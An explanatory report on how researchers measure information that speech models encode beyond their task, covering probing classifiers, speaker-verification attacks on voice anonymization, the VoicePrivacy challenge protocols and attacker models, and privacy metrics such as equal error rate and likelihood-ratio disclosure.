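# Measuring What a Model Knows Beyond the Task It Was Trained to Perform

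## What it means for a model to know more than its task

A machine-learning model trained for one task usually carries information about other things as well. For example, a speech recognizer is trained only on how well it turns recordings into text. But a second program can often tell who was speaking from the numbers the recognizer computes while producing that text, and to some extent the speaker's tone and age. Researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks measure this extra information to learn what the networks compute, while privacy researchers measure it to find out how easily it reveals a speaker's identity.

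In *Privacy-Preserving Adversarial Representation Learning in ASR*, Srivastava, Bellet and colleagues (2019) examined a speech recognizer that could be split between a user's device and a company's servers. The device would turn speech into vectors and the servers would turn the vectors into text, so the recording would never leave the device. They trained the recognizer on LibriSpeech, a public corpus of English audiobooks, and then trained a classifier to identify the speaker from the vectors alone. The classifier was right 46.3% of the time, compared with about 0.4% for random guessing among the 251 speakers. Classification from ordinary acoustic features was 93.1% accurate, so a good part of the information that identifies a speaker remained in the vectors, although training for transcription had removed a good part of it.

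*Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes* (Song and Shmatikov, 2019) uses a notation that fits this case and most others. The model is written as M = C ∘ E, an encoder E followed by a classifier C. The encoder turns an input x, here a recording, into a representation z = E(x), and C turns z into the output. (Speech researchers usually call C a decoder, because it produces a string of words rather than a single label.) The encoder consists of layers, each of which computes new vectors from those of the layer before, and z_l = E_l(x) is the representation at layer l. In a recognizer, each z_l is a sequence with one vector for each short stretch of audio. The task label y is what the model learns to predict, here the transcript. An attribute s is a fact about the input that is not part of the task label, such as the speaker's identity. Song and Shmatikov call it overlearning when a model comes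 to encode s anyway.

### Probes

The usual tool for finding s in z is a probe, a small classifier that predicts the attribute from the representation. The simplest kind is linear. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey, gives its form, which in this report's notation is ŝ = g(W z_l + b), where W is a matrix of learned weights, b is a vector of learned offsets, and g is a function that turns the resulting scores into a prediction.

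Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026), in *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, used a method typical of speech work. They froze three recognizers, so that later steps could not change their weights. They ran labeled clips through each one, kept the vectors from every layer, and averaged them over time to get one vector of 1,024 numbers per clip and layer. They then rescaled the numbers, using statistics from the training clips only, and fitted a linear probe for each layer. They scored the probes on clips from Common Voice, a crowd-sourced corpus, using speakers who were absent from the training clips. For the speaker's sex, the best layers gave a macro-F1, an accuracy-like score that weighs every class equally, of 0.92 to 0.94, where random guessing gives 0.50. Freezing makes this score informative about the recognizer, because if the recognizer could change while the probe learned, the probe's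 own training would put the attribute into the vectors.

Information about a speaker's identity can fit in very few numbers. In *Where Does Timbre Hide?*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained light classifiers on vectors from a small version of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognizer, using recordings of 20 Mandarin speakers. The classifiers named the right speaker 97.5% of the time from the third layer and 92.0% from the last. When the researchers compressed the third-layer vectors to eight numbers per recording, accuracy was still 74.5%, compared with 5% for guessing.

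A probe's score depends on the model, the probe, and the data used to train the probe (Belinkov, 2021, *Probing Classifiers*). A high score may partly reflect what the probe itself learned, and a low score may only mean that the probe was too simple.

### Known speakers and new ones

Picking one of 251 names is closed-set identification, in which every test speaker also appears in the training data and the attacker chooses from a list. Someone with a stranger's recording usually has no such list. In open-set verification, the attacker instead decides whether two recordings come from the same person, even when the speakers are absent from the training data. The attacker compares enrollment utterances, which are recordings already linked to a known speaker, with a trial utterance whose speaker is in question. A typical system reduces each recording to one vector, scores the pair by how close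 the vectors are, and declares a match when the score passes a threshold.

Such a system can reject a same-speaker pair, which is a miss, or accept a different-speaker pair, which is a false alarm. A stricter threshold gives fewer false alarms but more misses, so neither rate means much by itself. The standard summary is the equal error rate (EER), which *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2026) defines as the error rate at the threshold θ where the two rates are equal, P_fa(θ) = P_miss(θ).

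If a system is tested on 10 same-speaker pairs and 100 different-speaker pairs, and some threshold produces 2 misses and 20 false alarms, the miss rate is 2/10 and the false-alarm rate is 20/100. Both are 20%, so the EER is 20%. But only 8 of the 28 matches the system declares are correct, not four out of five, because different-speaker pairs were ten times as common.

A lower equal error rate (EER) means a stronger attacker. *Content Leakage in LibriSpeech and Its Impact on the Privacy Evaluation* (2026) explains that at 0% the attacker identifies the speaker of every trial utterance, and at 50% the decisions are random. Srivastava and colleagues also ran this test, with 997 same-speaker and 20,653 different-speaker pairs. Ordinary acoustic features gave an EER of 5.72%, while the recognizer's vectors gave 23.07%, or roughly 230 misses and 4,760 false alarms. The attack using the recognizer's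 vectors was much weaker but still far from chance, and it worked on people outside the training data.

### Present, readable, used, reported

Saying that the recognizer "knows" who is speaking can mean at least four things, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | What it means for the recognizer | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Present | The vectors carry information about the speaker | Any method at all recovers the speaker better than chance |
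| Readable | A reader with limited means, such as a linear probe, can extract it | That reader succeeds on recordings it has not seen |
| Used | The model's output depends on it | Changing the information changes the output |
| Reported | The model states it | The statement appears in the output |

Encryption shows most clearly how information can be present without being readable. An intercepted message in cipher contains the sender's plans in full, and someone with unlimited computing power could work them out. For anyone else it is noise. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turn this into a definition. Fix a family V of predictors that the reader may use. The information about s that this reader can get from z is

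I_V(z → s) = H_V(s | ∅) − H_V(s | z),

where H_V(s | z) is the smallest average prediction error (measured as negative log-likelihood) that any member of V achieves when given z, and H_V(s | ∅) is the same quantity without z. If V contains every possible function, the formula gives Shannon's mutual information, the classical measure of what is present. With a smaller V it measures what is readable.

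The two measures behave differently inside a network. Each layer computes its vectors from the layer before, so no layer can hold more information about the voice, in Shannon's sense, than the one before it, but readability can still rise. In *Heard but Not Heeded* (2026), linear probes on a large Whisper encoder picked the right one of seven speaking styles about 51% of the time at the first layer and about 83% at the last. The later layers rearranged the information already present into a form that a linear probe could read more accurately.

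In *On the Encoding of Gender in Transformer-based ASR Representations*, Krishnan, Abdullah and Klakow (2024) deliberately created a gap between what linear and non-linear probes could recover. They used wav2vec 2.0, a model pretrained on unlabeled audio and then tuned for speech recognition, and transformed the vectors at each layer so that the averages for male and female speakers were identical. Linear probes then detected gender at close to chance, but a small non-linear network could still recover it, especially in the early layers.

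Srivastava and colleagues tried to remove speaker identity from their recognizer's encoder by retraining it with a penalty whenever a speaker classifier succeeded on its vectors. Identification among the 251 speakers fell from 46.3% to 2.5%. But the equal error rate (EER) of a verification attack on new speakers also fell, from 23.07% to 19.56%, so that attack had become slightly stronger. It had learned from far more speech, and the encoder had not been trained against it. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, suggest a further reason. They tried five methods of finding the directions that carry speaker information in HuBERT, another speech model, and none captured that information well for people outside the data used to estimate the directions. Training an encoder to hide the differences among 251 speakers may therefore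 not hide the differences among other speakers.

Testing whether a model uses the information a probe can read requires an intervention. Krishnan and colleagues applied their erasure of gender at every layer and had the altered models transcribe LibriSpeech. The word error rate of wav2vec 2.0 went from 2.76% to 2.77%, so its transcripts hardly depended on the part that the erasure removed, even though gender had been easy to read from the original vectors. HuBERT's word error rate rose more, from 2.07% to 2.90%. Either its transcripts depend more on gender or the erasure damaged something else, and the word error rate alone is not enough to tell which.

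Bourrel and colleagues added a constant shift toward the female side to wav2vec 2.0's vectors for male speakers. The share of clips that a probe at the next layer classified as female rose from 8.09% to 99.87%, while the word error rate rose only from 36.76% to 36.88%. They distinguish between reading a property from a representation, moving the representation and improving the transcripts, and write that "None logically entails the next". Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, reached a compatible result without altering the vectors. They reconstructed the vectors of a recognition-tuned wav2vec 2.0 from acoustic measurements, speech sounds and speaker labels. Leaving out the speaker labels made very little difference to the reconstruction, although an ordinary probe could still identify speakers from the same vectors.

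A speech recognizer outputs only a transcript, so it cannot report anything about the speaker. A translation system with the same kind of encoder can show whether a model uses such information without reporting it. To translate "I was born" into French, for example, the system must choose between the masculine *né* and the feminine *née*. A reader can infer the speaker's gender from the ending, though the output never states it. In *Different Speech Translation Models Encode and Translate Speaker Gender Differently*, Fucci, Gaido and colleagues (2025) tested three translation systems on sentences where the voice was the only clue to gender. In the system whose vectors best supported a gender probe (macro-F1 about 95%), 78.5% of the scored words for female speakers took the feminine form. In the system with the weakest probe result (about 54%), only 14.3% did. Across systems and target languages,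 probe score and translation accuracy were almost perfectly correlated (R² = 0.99). With only three systems, this correlation makes it likely, but does not prove, that the systems use the gender information in their vectors.

Even when a model can answer questions about a voice, a probe may find information that its answers leave out. In *Beyond Transcription*, Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025) trained a probe on the encoder of a large Whisper model, and the probe identified the speaker's gender correctly 94.6% of the time. Qwen2-Audio, a chat model built on the same encoder, was right 87.8% of the time when asked. The comparison somewhat favors the probe because it was trained on 2,000 labeled examples from the same corpus and the researchers picked its best layer.

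### Why speaker privacy has a method for this

Anyone can check an attacker's guess about a speaker's identity, because a corpus such as LibriSpeech records who read each passage. Much of what researchers would like to find inside a model has no recorded answer to check against.

The field also assumes that an attacker is actively trying to extract the information. Since 2020, the VoicePrivacy challenges have asked teams to build voice anonymization, which alters speech to hide the speaker's identity while preserving the words. The organizers treat privacy as a game between a user who shares speech and an attacker who tries to identify the speaker, and they specify what the attacker has to work with. *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2025) measures protection as the lowest equal error rate (EER) that any attacker achieves. Researchers who want to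 understand a network often prefer simple probes, because a complex one may pick up features that the network never uses. For privacy, however, the failure of a simple probe is weak evidence of protection, because a stronger attacker may still succeed. When the organizers invited teams to attack seven anonymization systems, the best entries cut the EER by 25% to 44% relative to the standard attacker, and the organizers concluded that earlier tests had overestimated the protection. *The VoicePrivacy 2026 challenge evaluation plan* (2026) therefore includes an attacker pretrained on a very large body of converted voices.

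Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, pose the same problem, but with fewer known answers to check results against. A language model may encode information about the user or its own answers that does not appear in its output. How much of this information could such an attacker recover, and what would a failure to recover it prove?

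## How speaker-privacy tests define an attacker

Suppose a call center wants an outside company to transcribe its recordings without learning who the customers are. Before sending a recording, the call center uses software to replace the customer's voice with another voice, leaving the words unchanged. An employee of the outside company has a few clips of one customer, perhaps from videos posted online, and wants to find that customer's calls among the altered recordings.

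In the VoicePrivacy challenges, the altered recordings are the trial utterances and the employee's clips are the enrollment utterances. Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues (2026) call the speaker heard in an altered recording a pseudo-speaker, who need not be a real person. The user does well if the attacker's equal error rate (EER) is close to 50% and the speech is still useful for transcription or for analyzing emotion. The second condition prevents the user from succeeding by sending silence.

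### Objective, opportunity and resources

A failed attack shows little unless we know what the attacker had to work with. *Scenario of Use Scheme* (2024), a proposal for research on medical speech, lists what researchers should specify about both the attacker and the protector before building any protection. *The Impact of Side Information on Voice Privacy* (Thiombiano, Larson and colleagues, 2026) follows this scheme and describes an attacker by objective, opportunity and resources.

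The attacker's objective is what they want to find out, such as whether two recordings come from the same person, or what that person's legal name is. The opportunity is what the attacker can get hold of, such as a public collection of anonymized recordings. The resources include speech from the target, a copy of the anonymization software, training data and computing power. Most speaker-privacy tests fix the objective and the opportunity and vary the resources, above all how much the attacker knows about how the user altered the speech.

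### Four levels of knowledge

Early studies of voice anonymization assumed an attacker who did not know the speech had been altered. In *Evaluating Voice Conversion-Based Privacy Protection Against Informed Attackers*, Srivastava, Vauquier and colleagues (2019) objected that the protection might then depend entirely on keeping the method secret, which security researchers have long considered unsafe. An attacker may be able to learn the method by inspecting the code on a user's device or reading an open-source version. The researchers therefore defined ignorant, semi-informed and informed attackers, and later tests added a lazy-informed one.

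All four use a speaker verification model, but they differ in how they prepare the enrollment utterances and what speech they train the model on.

| Attacker | What the attacker knows | Enrollment utterances | Training data for the verification model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | Nothing about the alteration | Original speech | Original speech |
| Lazy-informed | The anonymization system | Speech the attacker has anonymized | Original speech |
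| Semi-informed | The system and its rule for choosing new voices, but not the choices it made for the user | Speech the attacker has anonymized, with new random choices | Speech the attacker has anonymized, with new random choices |
| Informed | The system, the rule and the actual choices | Speech the attacker has anonymized, with the user's own choices | Speech the attacker has anonymized in the same way |

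The ignorant attacker compares natural voices with altered ones, using a model trained only on natural voices. The lazy-informed attacker reduces this mismatch by altering the enrollment utterances too. The semi-informed attacker also retrains the model on altered voices, so it can learn which speaker characteristics remain after the alteration.

Retraining substantially lowers the attacker's error rate. *Listen to the Features* (Schneider, Zabkowski and colleagues, 2026) presents an anonymization system built for the 2026 VoicePrivacy challenge and reports results for both kinds of attacker. On the same altered speech, the lazy-informed attacker had an EER of 21.16% and the semi-informed attacker 11.43%. Retraining needs no secret information beyond what the lazy-informed attacker has, because anyone with the software can run it on a public corpus.

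### The 2019 experiment

Srivastava and colleagues tested their three attackers on 29 LibriSpeech speakers, with 438 enrollment utterances and 1,496 trial utterances. The attackers could train on 460 hours of speech from other people. The researchers altered the trial utterances with voice conversion, which makes one person's speech sound like that of another person, the target. Two of their three conversion methods shifted the voice's frequencies. The third, based on disentanglement, used a neural network with one encoder for the content of the speech and another for the speaker. It combined the content of the user's recording with the target's speaker information.

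They also varied how the software picks the target. It could draw a new target at random for every recording, draw one target for each user and keep it, or use the same target for everyone. The results below are for the disentanglement method against attackers who compared recordings using x-vectors, which are speaker vectors that a neural network computes. On unaltered speech, the same kind of attack had an EER of 4.31%.

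| Attacker | New target for each recording | One fixed target per user | Same target for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | 30.59% | 32.20% | 27.68% |
| Semi-informed | 5.42% | 43.03% | 13.64% |
| Informed | 5.52% | 0.20% | 4.71% |

When each recording gets a new target voice, the conversion seems to protect users fairly well against an ignorant attacker, whose EER is 30.59%. A semi-informed attacker lowers the EER to 5.42%, almost as low as on unaltered speech. This attacker's training data includes each person in many different target voices, so the model can't use the target voice to tell speakers apart. It has to rely on what the conversion left of the original voice, which was evidently a good deal.

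The disentanglement method also made the words much harder to recognize. With random targets, a speech recognizer trained on the converted speech had a word error rate of 115.1%, compared with 9.4% for original speech. The rate can exceed 100% because it counts inserted words. The converted speech was nearly useless for transcription but still revealed who was speaking. One of the frequency-shifting methods did much less damage, with a word error rate of 15.9%, and the EER also fell, from 27.38% for the ignorant attacker to 6.32% for the semi-informed one.

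### Why a better-informed attacker can do worse

With one fixed target voice per user, the semi-informed attacker had an EER of 43.03%, worse than the ignorant attacker's 32.20%. The semi-informed attacker knows that each user keeps a single target but not which one, so it draws a new target for each enrolled speaker. The same person then usually has one voice in the enrollment utterances and a different voice in the trial utterances. Training probably adds to the error, because every speaker in the converted training data also has a single target voice. The model can learn to recognize speakers by their target voices, which is misleading in the test. The ignorant attacker avoids this problem by using a model of natural voices.

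The informed attacker knows each user's target voice and can convert the enrollment utterances to it. The EER drops to 0.20%, far below the 4.31% for unaltered speech, because the target voice that misled the semi-informed attacker now identifies the user more reliably than the user's own voice does. Srivastava and colleagues considered such complete knowledge unrealistic in most cases, except where all users share one target.

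Extra knowledge does not make it impossible to carry out a simpler attack. A semi-informed attacker who notices that retraining has backfired can go back to the original model and the original enrollment utterances. For this reason, the protection that an anonymization system g offers depends on the best attacker that the specification allows. If A is the set of all such attackers, then

protection(g) = min over a in A of EER(a, g).

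Adding knowledge enlarges A, so the minimum EER over A can fall or stay the same but cannot rise. In the fixed-target case, the better of the two attackers who do not know the targets has an EER of 32.20%, which is the figure to report for that level of knowledge. Reporting 43.03% would overstate the system's privacy, because the higher EER results from the attacker's mistake.

No test can try every member of A, so a measured EER is an upper limit on the protection, and a cleverer attacker may lower it. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledged that finding the best attacker of a given type is hard. In their tests of the disentanglement method with random targets, ignorant attackers using i-vectors, an older statistical kind of speaker vector, had an EER of 49.85%, about what coin-flipping would give. With x-vectors, the EER was 30.59%, though the speech and the attackers' knowledge were the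 same. A researcher who had tried only i-vectors would have declared the speech anonymous.

### The VoicePrivacy 2024 protocol

The VoicePrivacy challenges made these attackers a common test. *The VoicePrivacy 2020 Challenge* (2021) presents several attack models for the first edition, which Tomashenko and colleagues list as ignorant, lazy-informed and semi-informed. The 2022 and 2024 editions used only the semi-informed attacker. The rules for choosing a pseudo-speaker also changed. In 2020 and 2022, the test data had one pseudo-speaker for each speaker, as in the fixed-target arrangement that confused the semi-informed attacker in 2019. Since 2024, the software has had to treat each utterance separately.

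The 2024 test runs as follows.

1. The user anonymizes each trial utterance. The software chooses a pseudo-speaker independently for every utterance, or uses one pseudo-speaker for all of them, and may not rely on labels that identify the speakers.
2. The attacker runs the same software on the enrollment utterances, so that both sides of every comparison have the same kind of alteration.
3. The attacker anonymizes 104,014 further LibriSpeech utterances, about 364 hours from 921 people, and trains a verification model on them. The model is an ECAPA-TDNN, a standard neural network for recognizing speakers.
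4. The model computes a vector for each utterance. The attacker averages the vectors of each enrolled speaker to get e, takes the vector t of a trial utterance, and scores the pair by the cosine of the angle between them, e·t / (‖e‖‖t‖).
5. The organizers compute the EER from 997 same-speaker pairs and 20,653 different-speaker pairs. They do this separately for women and men, and average the two results.

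Every pair in the 2024 test is either two women or two men, so the attacker cannot reject a pair just because one voice is male and the other female. On unaltered speech, the attacker made far fewer errors with men than with women. The EER was 0.4% for men and 8.8% for women, averaging to the 4.6% that the organizers report.

To check usefulness, the organizers take a speech recognizer and an emotion classifier, both trained on original speech, and run them on the altered speech. They measure the recognizer's word error rate and the share of utterances the classifier gets right, averaged across four emotions. Teams compete on usefulness within four privacy categories, with minimum EERs of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%.

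Thirteen teams entered 36 systems in 2024, and six of the systems reached the 40% category. The highest EER, 49.5%, came from a Johns Hopkins University system that transcribes speech with Whisper and then synthesizes new speech from the transcript. Only the words pass between the two stages, so the speaker's voice cannot reach the output. The word error rate was low, at 3.75% compared with 1.85% for unaltered speech, but the emotion score fell from 71% to 30.6%, where guessing would give 25%. Another system from the same team randomly chose either this method or voice conversion for each utterance. Its emotion score was higher, at 47%, but its EER was only 41.3%.

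The test result also depends on how carefully the teams prepare the attacker's training data. A system based on a neural audio codec, which compresses speech into discrete units, seemed to offer the best compromise in the top category, with an EER of 40.4% and an emotion score of 60.8%. But the team had not anonymized the attacker's training data utterance by utterance, as the rules required. Tomashenko and colleagues warn that this can weaken the attacker and make the protection look stronger than it is.

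### Stronger attackers for the same systems

An EER near 50% may mean that the software hid the speaker, or that the attacker's model learned little. Panariello, Meyer and colleagues (2025), in *The risks and detection of overestimated privacy protection in voice anonymisation*, point out that a poorly trained verification model makes any anonymization system look better. The standard attacker of 2024 was semi-informed, the strongest type then in use, but it was a modest example of that type, with one fixed architecture, untuned settings, ordinary acoustic features and a single training corpus. *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge Evaluation Plan* (2024) notes that real attackers, by contrast, can use any clue or resource available.

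Of the seven systems in the Attacker Challenge, three were the organizers' own baselines and four were entries that had reached the 40% category in 2024. Participants received the altered trial utterances, original and altered versions of the enrollment and training speech, a description of each system, and its software where available. In the results paper, Tomashenko and colleagues report that 41 teams registered and 11 submitted 55 sets of results. For each of the seven systems, the best attack cut the EER by between 7 and 18 percentage points, which is the 25% to 44% reduction mentioned earlier.

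Team A.20 had the best attack on six of the seven systems. The standard attacker trained its model from scratch on anonymized speech from 921 speakers, so it had to learn to tell people apart from that speech alone. A.20 started with a speaker verification model that already did this well on ordinary speech. The team adapted it to each system's output with LoRA, which trains a small number of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The adapted model kept what it had learned about voices in general and had to learn only how the anonymization had changed them.

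Team A.5 won on the remaining system, from Johns Hopkins, which picks between two methods at random. The team trained the network that produces speaker vectors on a mixture of datasets. It trained a separate scoring component on anonymized speech, which estimated how much vectors vary within one speaker and between speakers instead of only measuring the angle between two vectors. The team also hid random parts of the training spectrograms, which discourages a network from relying on any single detail.

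Under the best attacks, the four systems that had scored at least 40% dropped to the 20% category. Some protection remained, since the best systems still had EERs above 25%. The ranking of the systems also changed, so researchers cannot correct the 2024 results by subtracting a constant from each score. A system may do well against a weak attacker because the speaker information it leaves in the audio happens to be information that attacker cannot detect.

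*VoxATtack* (2025) reports that a participating team used TitaNet-Large, another pretrained speaker model, to train one attacker for all systems, but this proved ineffective. Each system seems to leave its own traces, which an attacker has to learn separately.

Some of the remaining clues have little to do with how a voice sounds. *VoxATtack* combines the audio with the text of what the person said. One entry in the Attacker Challenge was trained on text alone, though it broke the rules by using an undeclared language model. In *Exploiting Context-dependent Duration Features for Voice Anonymization Attack Systems*, Tomashenko, Vincent and Tommasi built attackers from the timing of speech, including how long a person holds each sound in a given context. Anonymization software may leave these habits unchanged. For example, one of the 2024 baselines replaced the speaker vector and altered the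 pitch and energy of every sound, but kept each sound's original duration.

### The 2026 challenge

For the fourth edition, the organizers built some of these lessons into the standard attacker. According to *The VoicePrivacy 2026 challenge evaluation plan*, the new attacker starts from WavLM, a speech model pretrained on 94,000 hours of audio. The organizers trained it further, together with an ECAPA-TDNN network, on about 9,000 hours of converted speech from several voice-conversion systems. Most anonymization systems now rely on voice conversion, so this speech resembles what the attacker will face. The last step is still semi-informed, with the attacker fine-tuning the model on speech from the system under test.

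The English track also adds male-female pairs, raising the number of different-speaker pairs from 20,653 to 40,807. The organizers considered it unrealistic to leave these pairs out because an attacker who receives an altered recording does not know whether the software preserved the speaker's gender.

One of the organizers' baselines, B5, had an EER of about 34% in 2024 and has 21.28% in the 2026 plan. The drop reflects both the new attacker and the new list of pairs, and the plan does not separate their effects. *LiveAnon* (2026), a study of anonymization for live speech, therefore reports results under the 2024 and 2026 protocols separately.

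A second track covers French, Spanish, English and German. Two of its baselines, BM2 and BM3, transcribe the speech and synthesize it again in a new voice. BM2 takes pitch, loudness and the length of each sound from the original recording, with some changes to pitch and loudness. BM3 estimates all three from the transcript. The average EER was 11.81% for BM2 and 40.54% for BM3, so the features of delivery that BM2 kept were probably enough to identify many speakers. BM3's EER was about 46% to 47% in French, Spanish and German but only 22.69% in English. The organizers tuned a separate attacker for each language, so the lower English figure may come from the attackers as well as from the anonymization.

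Entries were due at the end of June 2026. Schneider and colleagues, who entered the English track, report that the organizers later fixed an error in how the attacker's software normalized speaker vectors, updated the list of pairs, and rescored the entries. EERs in the English track fell by about 2.5 percentage points on average, and the corrected scores determine the final ranking.

| System in the English track | EER before correction | EER after correction |
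|---|---|---|
| Unaltered speech | 3.91% | 3.41% |
| Baseline B3 | 16.85% | 14.24% |
| Baseline B4 | 14.33% | 11.13% |
| Baseline B5 | 21.28% | 17.05% |
| Schneider and colleagues' entry | 11.43% | 8.92% |

The correction took Schneider and colleagues' entry below the 10% minimum for the lowest privacy category, although the anonymization software had not changed. Their system had no training objective for hiding the speaker. It was meant to preserve the words, and its word error rate was 2.59%, compared with 4.26% for the best baseline.

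### Information that comes with the recording

The attackers described so far have only speech to work with. But a recording often comes with other facts, such as the caller's location, and European data protection law takes into account all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use to identify a person. Thiombiano and colleagues studied an attacker who has such side information. Unlike the attackers in the VoicePrivacy tests, this one tries to find a rule that picks out exactly one person in a dataset, without necessarily learning the person's name.

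No public dataset combines voices with detailed personal facts, and collecting one would create the risk that the researchers wanted to study. So they gave each of the 22,024 speakers in the English part of Common Voice an invented place of residence. The places followed the 2021 census figures for Rutland, a small English district, including the mix of ages and genders in each neighborhood. The researchers then anonymized the speech with a baseline from the 2024 challenge.

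The attacker's rule matches anyone who lives in the same area as the target and whose voice is similar enough to the target's. The similarity threshold is set so that the rule should match one person on average. If there are n candidates and the matches are independent, the rule will match exactly one person by chance with probability (1 − 1/n)^(n−1), or about 0.37 when n is large. Only a success rate above this level is evidence that the voice helped.

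Speech that barely helps an attacker single out one person among thousands can help much more when side information narrows the candidates. With 12,800 candidates and one test utterance from each, a semi-informed attacker who had only the speech isolated one person with probability 0.380, compared with 0.368 expected by chance. Knowing the target's census output area, the smallest unit in the study, reduced the candidates to about 123 and raised the probability to 0.585. If the attacker also knew that the target lived alone, about 24 candidates remained and the probability reached 0.718. The probability by chance for groups of that size is 0.378, so the voice added 0.340, compared with 0.012 when the attacker had no side information.

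An ignorant attacker gained much less from the same information, going from 0.343 to 0.395. Location helped the semi-informed attacker less when recordings were longer. With 3,200 candidates and 30 utterances per person, speech alone isolated someone with probability 0.95. Side information therefore matters most for short recordings, where people appear safest in tests based on speech alone. Knowing the locations of only 10% of the speakers was enough to increase the risk.

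These figures depend on the location data being correct. Because the researchers assigned locations without using the recordings, a speaker's accent in their data is unrelated to where the speaker lives. In real data the two might be related, and if the accent survived anonymization, the attacker would have one more clue.

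## How leakage is scored

Most of the results so far are equal error rates (EERs), which summarize how well an attacker judges pairs of recordings. The employee of the transcription company, however, has to find the customer's call among thousands. One confident match would be enough, and if the search fails, the callers' sex or accent may still be worth knowing. The EER measures little of this because it is an average over pairs. Tomashenko and colleagues acknowledge that the EER, the main privacy measure in their own challenges, can stay the same while the risk to particular users changes. Researchers have therefore proposed other measures, which often disagree with the EER and with one another.

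### Error rates above 50%

*Benchmarking and challenges in security and privacy for voice biometrics* (2021) explains that perfect anonymization would give same-speaker and different-speaker pairs the same distribution of scores. The EER would then be 50%. An EER above 50% does not mean better privacy, because an attacker who notices that most decisions are wrong can reverse them all. At an EER of 80%, for example, the attacker wrongly rejects 80% of same-speaker pairs and wrongly accepts 80% of different-speaker pairs. Reversing every decision makes the attacker right 80% of the time, so the scores are as informative as they would be at an EER of 20%.

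An EER near or above 50% can also come from comparing altered trial utterances with original enrollment utterances. *Introducing the VoicePrivacy Initiative* (2020) reports EERs of 47% to 58% for such comparisons, and 26% to 37% when the attacker also alters the enrollment utterances.

### Confident matches at low false-alarm rates

Average accuracy can hide serious leakage, a problem well known from membership inference, in which an attacker tries to tell whether a particular example was in a model's training data. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) compares two hypothetical attacks. Attack A is always right about a known 0.1% of people and guesses at random about everyone else. Attack B is right 50.05% of the time about anyone. Attack A has the same average accuracy (0.001 × 100% + 0.999 × 50% = 50.05%), but it is a serious breach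 for the people it identifies, while attack B is practically useless.

Carlini and colleagues found the same problem in a real attack on an image classifier. The attack relies on models usually making smaller errors on their training examples, and it was right 60% of the time. But among the 1% of examples with the smallest errors, only 48% came from the training data, and at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% the attack found no training examples. They therefore recommend reporting how many training examples an attack finds when false alarms are very rare. *LeakBoost* (2026) describes this as the convention in recent membership-inference research.

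*VoxGuard* (Tsaprazlis, Lertpetchpun et al., 2025) applied the idea to speech altered by the VoicePrivacy baseline B5. It compared two attackers that used the same speaker model, retrained on altered speech, and the same 30 enrollment utterances per person. One averaged the 30 enrollment vectors and compared the result with the trial utterance, as in the VoicePrivacy test. The other used the trial utterance's highest similarity to any single enrollment utterance, so that averaging could not hide one very close match.

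| Attacker | EER | Same-speaker pairs found at 0.01% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 30 vectors | 36.3% | 0.18% |
| Closest of 30 vectors | 35.1% | 18.8% |

The EERs are nearly equal, but at the strict threshold one attacker would find the target far more often. In a search through 10,000 other people's recordings, either attacker would get about 3,500 false matches at the EER threshold, too many to be useful. At the strict threshold, each would get about one false match, and the attacker who used the closest vector would find the target in almost one of every five tries, compared with about one in 550 for the other.

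Measuring a false-alarm rate as low as 0.01% takes a very large test. Tsaprazlis and colleagues used 100,000 pairs, half of them from different speakers, so that rate means only five false alarms. In the VoicePrivacy 2024 test, it would mean about two.

### The strength of the evidence

Neither kind of error rate expresses how much an attacker should believe a particular match. Forensic scientists express this with a likelihood ratio,

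l = p(score | same speaker) / p(score | different speakers).

A ratio of 1 is no evidence either way. A ratio of 100 means the score is 100 times as likely if the speakers are the same as if they are different. The attacker multiplies the prior odds by the ratio l, so someone who started at even odds now has odds of 100 to 1, but someone looking for one person among 10,000 still has odds of only about 1 to 100.

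The log-likelihood-ratio cost measures how good such ratios are over a whole test:

C_llr = ½ [mean of log₂(1 + 1/l) over same-speaker pairs + mean of log₂(1 + l) over different-speaker pairs].

The log-likelihood-ratio cost is 0 for perfect evidence and 1 bit if every ratio is 1. It penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A same-speaker pair with l = 9 contributes log₂(10/9), or 0.15 bits, to the same-speaker average, while one with l = 1/9 contributes log₂(10), or 3.32 bits. A high cost can therefore mean either that the voice is well hidden or that the attacker's scores are on the wrong scale. *Introducing the VoicePrivacy Initiative* found the measure hard to interpret for this reason. Researchers also compute a minimum cost, after using the true answers to convert the scores into well-scaled ratios. In the same paper's tests, the minimum cost behaved much like the EER.

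C_llr assumes an attacker who starts at even odds. Nautsch, Patino and colleagues (2020), in *The Privacy ZEBRA*, removed this assumption by averaging over every possible starting probability π. Their expected disclosure is

D = ∫₀¹ [H(π) − ECE(π)] dπ,

where H(π) is the attacker's uncertainty before seeing the score and ECE(π), the empirical cross-entropy, is the uncertainty that remains afterward. The result runs from 0 for perfect privacy to about 0.721 bits for none.

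ZEBRA's second measure, worst-case disclosure, is the largest value of |log₁₀ l| in the test. It uses the absolute value because strong evidence that someone was *not* the speaker also reveals information. A letter grade, from 0 for no evidence to F for a ratio of at least a million, makes the result easier to read.

Nautsch and colleagues tried both measures on the women's recordings in the LibriSpeech test set, using the two baselines of the 2020 VoicePrivacy challenge. B1 replaces the speaker vector and B2 shifts the voice's resonances.

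| Speech | Expected disclosure | Worst-case log₁₀ l | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.58 bits | 3.98 | C |
| B2 | 0.36 bits | 3.58 | C |
| B1 | 0.11 bits | 2.27 | C |

B1 removed about four fifths of the average disclosure. But its worst pair still had a ratio of about 186, which would take an attacker from even odds to 186 to 1. This worst-case figure depends on a single pair, so it is less stable than an average. The researchers also scaled the ratios using the true answers, which a real attacker would have to estimate.

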